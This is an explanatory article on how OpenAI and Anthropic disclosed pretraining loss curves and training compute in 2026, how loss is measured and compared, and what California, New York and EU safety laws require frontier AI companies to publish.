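Details about computing power are more sensitive, but Anthropic called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, which would make it useful for enforcing a slowdown. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it divides that power, because the company dropped METR's planned check of how much went to safety.

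Anthropic said in the September post, which Wheatley quotes, that everyone should try to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Seven weeks later, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a more technical measurement, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it uses internally.

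Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a researcher calculates loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 20%, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 1.61) / 2, or 1.15, while a perfect model's loss would be 0.

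OpenAI measured the loss of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on a sample of its own code. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, which means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40.5%. GPT-4.5's was about 0.876, or 41.6%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A model that starts at 40.5% would reach 41.4% after a year at the old rate, or 47.3% at the new one.

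Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing the numbers "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted companies to adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Rivals learned that OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly again and that its internal model had a lower loss than anything it had released. The disclosure is a rare look at a lead in internal models, but rivals still have to guess how much more useful the lower loss makes the model.

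Rivals may have known some of this already. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the curve largely matches public information. OpenAI had famously struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up on delayed work, and AI need not have contributed much.

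If so, "seven times" exaggerates the change, because it compares the recovery with an unusually slow period. On METR's fitted lines, the average fall over the whole period is 0.04 to 0.05 a year. The recent pace is three to four times that, which is still fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees a long stall in pretraining. He reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

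The chart also doesn't plot the losses against the computing power used for training, which Raschka would have liked to see. Competitors would most want to know whether OpenAI found a better method or just did a bigger training run, and they can't tell without that comparison. A rival with enough chips could match a bigger run, but it would have to discover or copy a better method.

### Why nobody can rank the companies by loss

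Companies measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. They also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company cuts the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token will be 0.90 and 1.125. The second company looks well behind only because its tokens are longer.

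Differences in tokenization can also affect comparisons between models from the same company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

Anthropic holds that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves. Even that comparison is rough. If each model's total loss on the example file falls by 10, the averages fall by 0.10 and 0.125, so the second company appears to be improving faster even though both improved equally. It is safer to compare a company's pace with its own earlier pace, as METR did.

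A company could also deliberately make its progress look faster or slower than it is. Training on more code would lower its loss on code even if the model got no better at anything else. It could look slow by choosing a sample on which its models had improved little. Readers can't rule out either without knowing how the company chose its sample.

### Anthropic's answer

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He noted that AI companies rarely share such data and said he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's own loss curve. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

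To show this, Kaplan set the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

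A company could therefore publish an honest loss curve and still conceal a large lead. Ivanov estimated how large in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose over time about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the big companies' models. If it does, a company whose loss didn't change for a year could still make half a year's normal progress, and the curve wouldn't show it.

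A rival that looked only at loss might also overestimate how much OpenAI had improved. OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in early 2026, but two general capability indexes show no such bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

The most surprising news in Kaplan's post was that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that these totals included reinforcement learning.

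At 40% of their rated speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $140 million, excluding failed experiments, staff and data. This is small next to the nearly $900 billion Anthropic has committed to computing power and infrastructure.

Outsiders began using the number at once. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, he wrote that he now thought they had used about half as many chips as he had assumed and were about 30% smaller. He also used Anthropic's loss curve to guess which models benefited from new training methods. These guesses may be wrong, but a competitor with its own training records could make better ones.

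Readers can also draw inferences from charts with few labels. METR's assessment of Anthropic included scores for unnamed internal models, two of which had the same dates as public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) interprets each of these two and its public counterpart as versions of the same pretrained model, about three weeks of progress apart.

The computing figure probably helps rivals more than the loss curve does. Companies with less money can see from it that they may not need the largest cluster of chips to build a model near the frontier, which could encourage them to try. The figure doesn't show which methods made this possible. It also doesn't show how much computing Anthropic's largest models used, since it covers only "most" of the models released. Nesov thinks the Mythos models probably used more.

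Investors could take the figure as a sign that Anthropic gets a lot out of its chips, but also that a competitor with good ideas could enter cheaply. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models.

### Exchange, or only what is cheap?

Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI did. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to do so and had quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

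Companies that would otherwise stay silent can benefit from disclosing information if their rivals do the same. Suppose a company that publishes a loss curve loses 10 points because of what its rival learns, but gains 4 in public trust. It gains another 8 if it can read the rival's curve. A company that publishes alone loses 6 points overall, but if both publish, each gains 2.

This doesn't fully explain Anthropic's reply, because OpenAI had already published. Anthropic could have read OpenAI's curve, gained the 8 and kept its own curve secret. It must have cared about future exchanges, valued public trust more than in this example, or thought its curve gave little away. The first explanation is plausible, since Anthropic plans to share more data with OpenAI and others. But under Darrough's theory of information sharing between competitors, companies may regret agreeing to share once they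 know what they have to reveal.

Publishing the loss curves arguably told rivals little. The curves don't reveal methods, and rivals can't use them to rank the companies. OpenAI also stood to gain from publishing a steep curve, because it was trying to raise money privately. Investors who thought it had fallen behind in pretraining could now see that it was recovering.

Anthropic's reasons for changing its mind are less clear. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and strongly suspected that METR's unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic published in December what it had withheld in November on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Perhaps the figures were never very sensitive, or perhaps OpenAI's disclosure made secrecy look worse. Anthropic had also finished selling its shares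 between the two decisions, so it no longer had to worry about how a new disclosure would fit with the prospectus.

Still, both companies disclosed some sensitive information. Both plotted models they hadn't released, and Anthropic disclosed a limit on its training compute, while OpenAI's chart had given no comparable figure. The disclosures suggest that companies can ease the conflict by choosing carefully which measurements to exchange. To agree on a slowdown, they need to know how fast each of them is improving, whereas a rival deciding how hard to compete would rather know who is ahead. Loss curves on private code give some evidence of how fast companies are improving and almost none of who is ahead, so companies can share them with little competitive risk.

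A more demanding exchange would measure every company's models on the same hidden text, count loss per character instead of per token, and publish the computing power used for each model. An evaluator such as METR could hold the text so that nobody trained on it. The results would come much closer to revealing each company's lead in pretraining, and how readily the companies agreed to the exchange would be better evidence of their willingness to share than the two curves are.

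### What safety laws make companies publish

Companies can stop voluntary disclosures whenever they become inconvenient. California, New York and the European Union have rules that require some disclosure about the most capable models, but much of the sensitive information goes only to officials.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators rewrote in 2026 to follow California's closely. In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

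| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessment | Much the same | A summary of training data and, under the code, summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where needed to deal with serious risks |
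| What goes only to officials | Summaries of the risks from internal models, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar information, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Full safety frameworks and model reports, incident reports, and technical details such as training compute |
| False statements banned | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether it follows its framework | Much the same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to officials who ask for it |
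| What companies may redact | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards, but only from the public summaries |

The most extensive safety duties in both states apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws' future is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and Congress could override them.

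These rules mostly don't require companies to inform their rivals. A competitor can learn from a published safety framework what a company tests for and how it plans to respond, but not how it trains its models. The regular summaries California requires are the most direct attempt to cover internal models, but the state's public records law doesn't give outsiders a right to see them. The EU's rules apply mainly to models on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only internally may not be covered.

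California also requires a company that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. These requirements wouldn't have covered METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the law didn't require anyone to publish.

SB 53's ban on false statements covers understatement that securities law might miss, because it applies even if nobody bought or sold a share. A company that falsely told a journalist that its internal model couldn't help with serious cyberattacks could violate it. But the ban applies only to statements about certain dangers, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so playing down how much a model speeds up research might not count. The law also excuses statements that were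 reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Judging by Kaplan's figure for training compute, most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably fall below that threshold. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above it, and it publishes safety reports on smaller models anyway. But a company that wanted to disclose less could lawfully release a very capable model in California without the report required for frontier models, if it trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

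The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules once it reaches 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so those rules probably cover many of these models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the state should update its definition.
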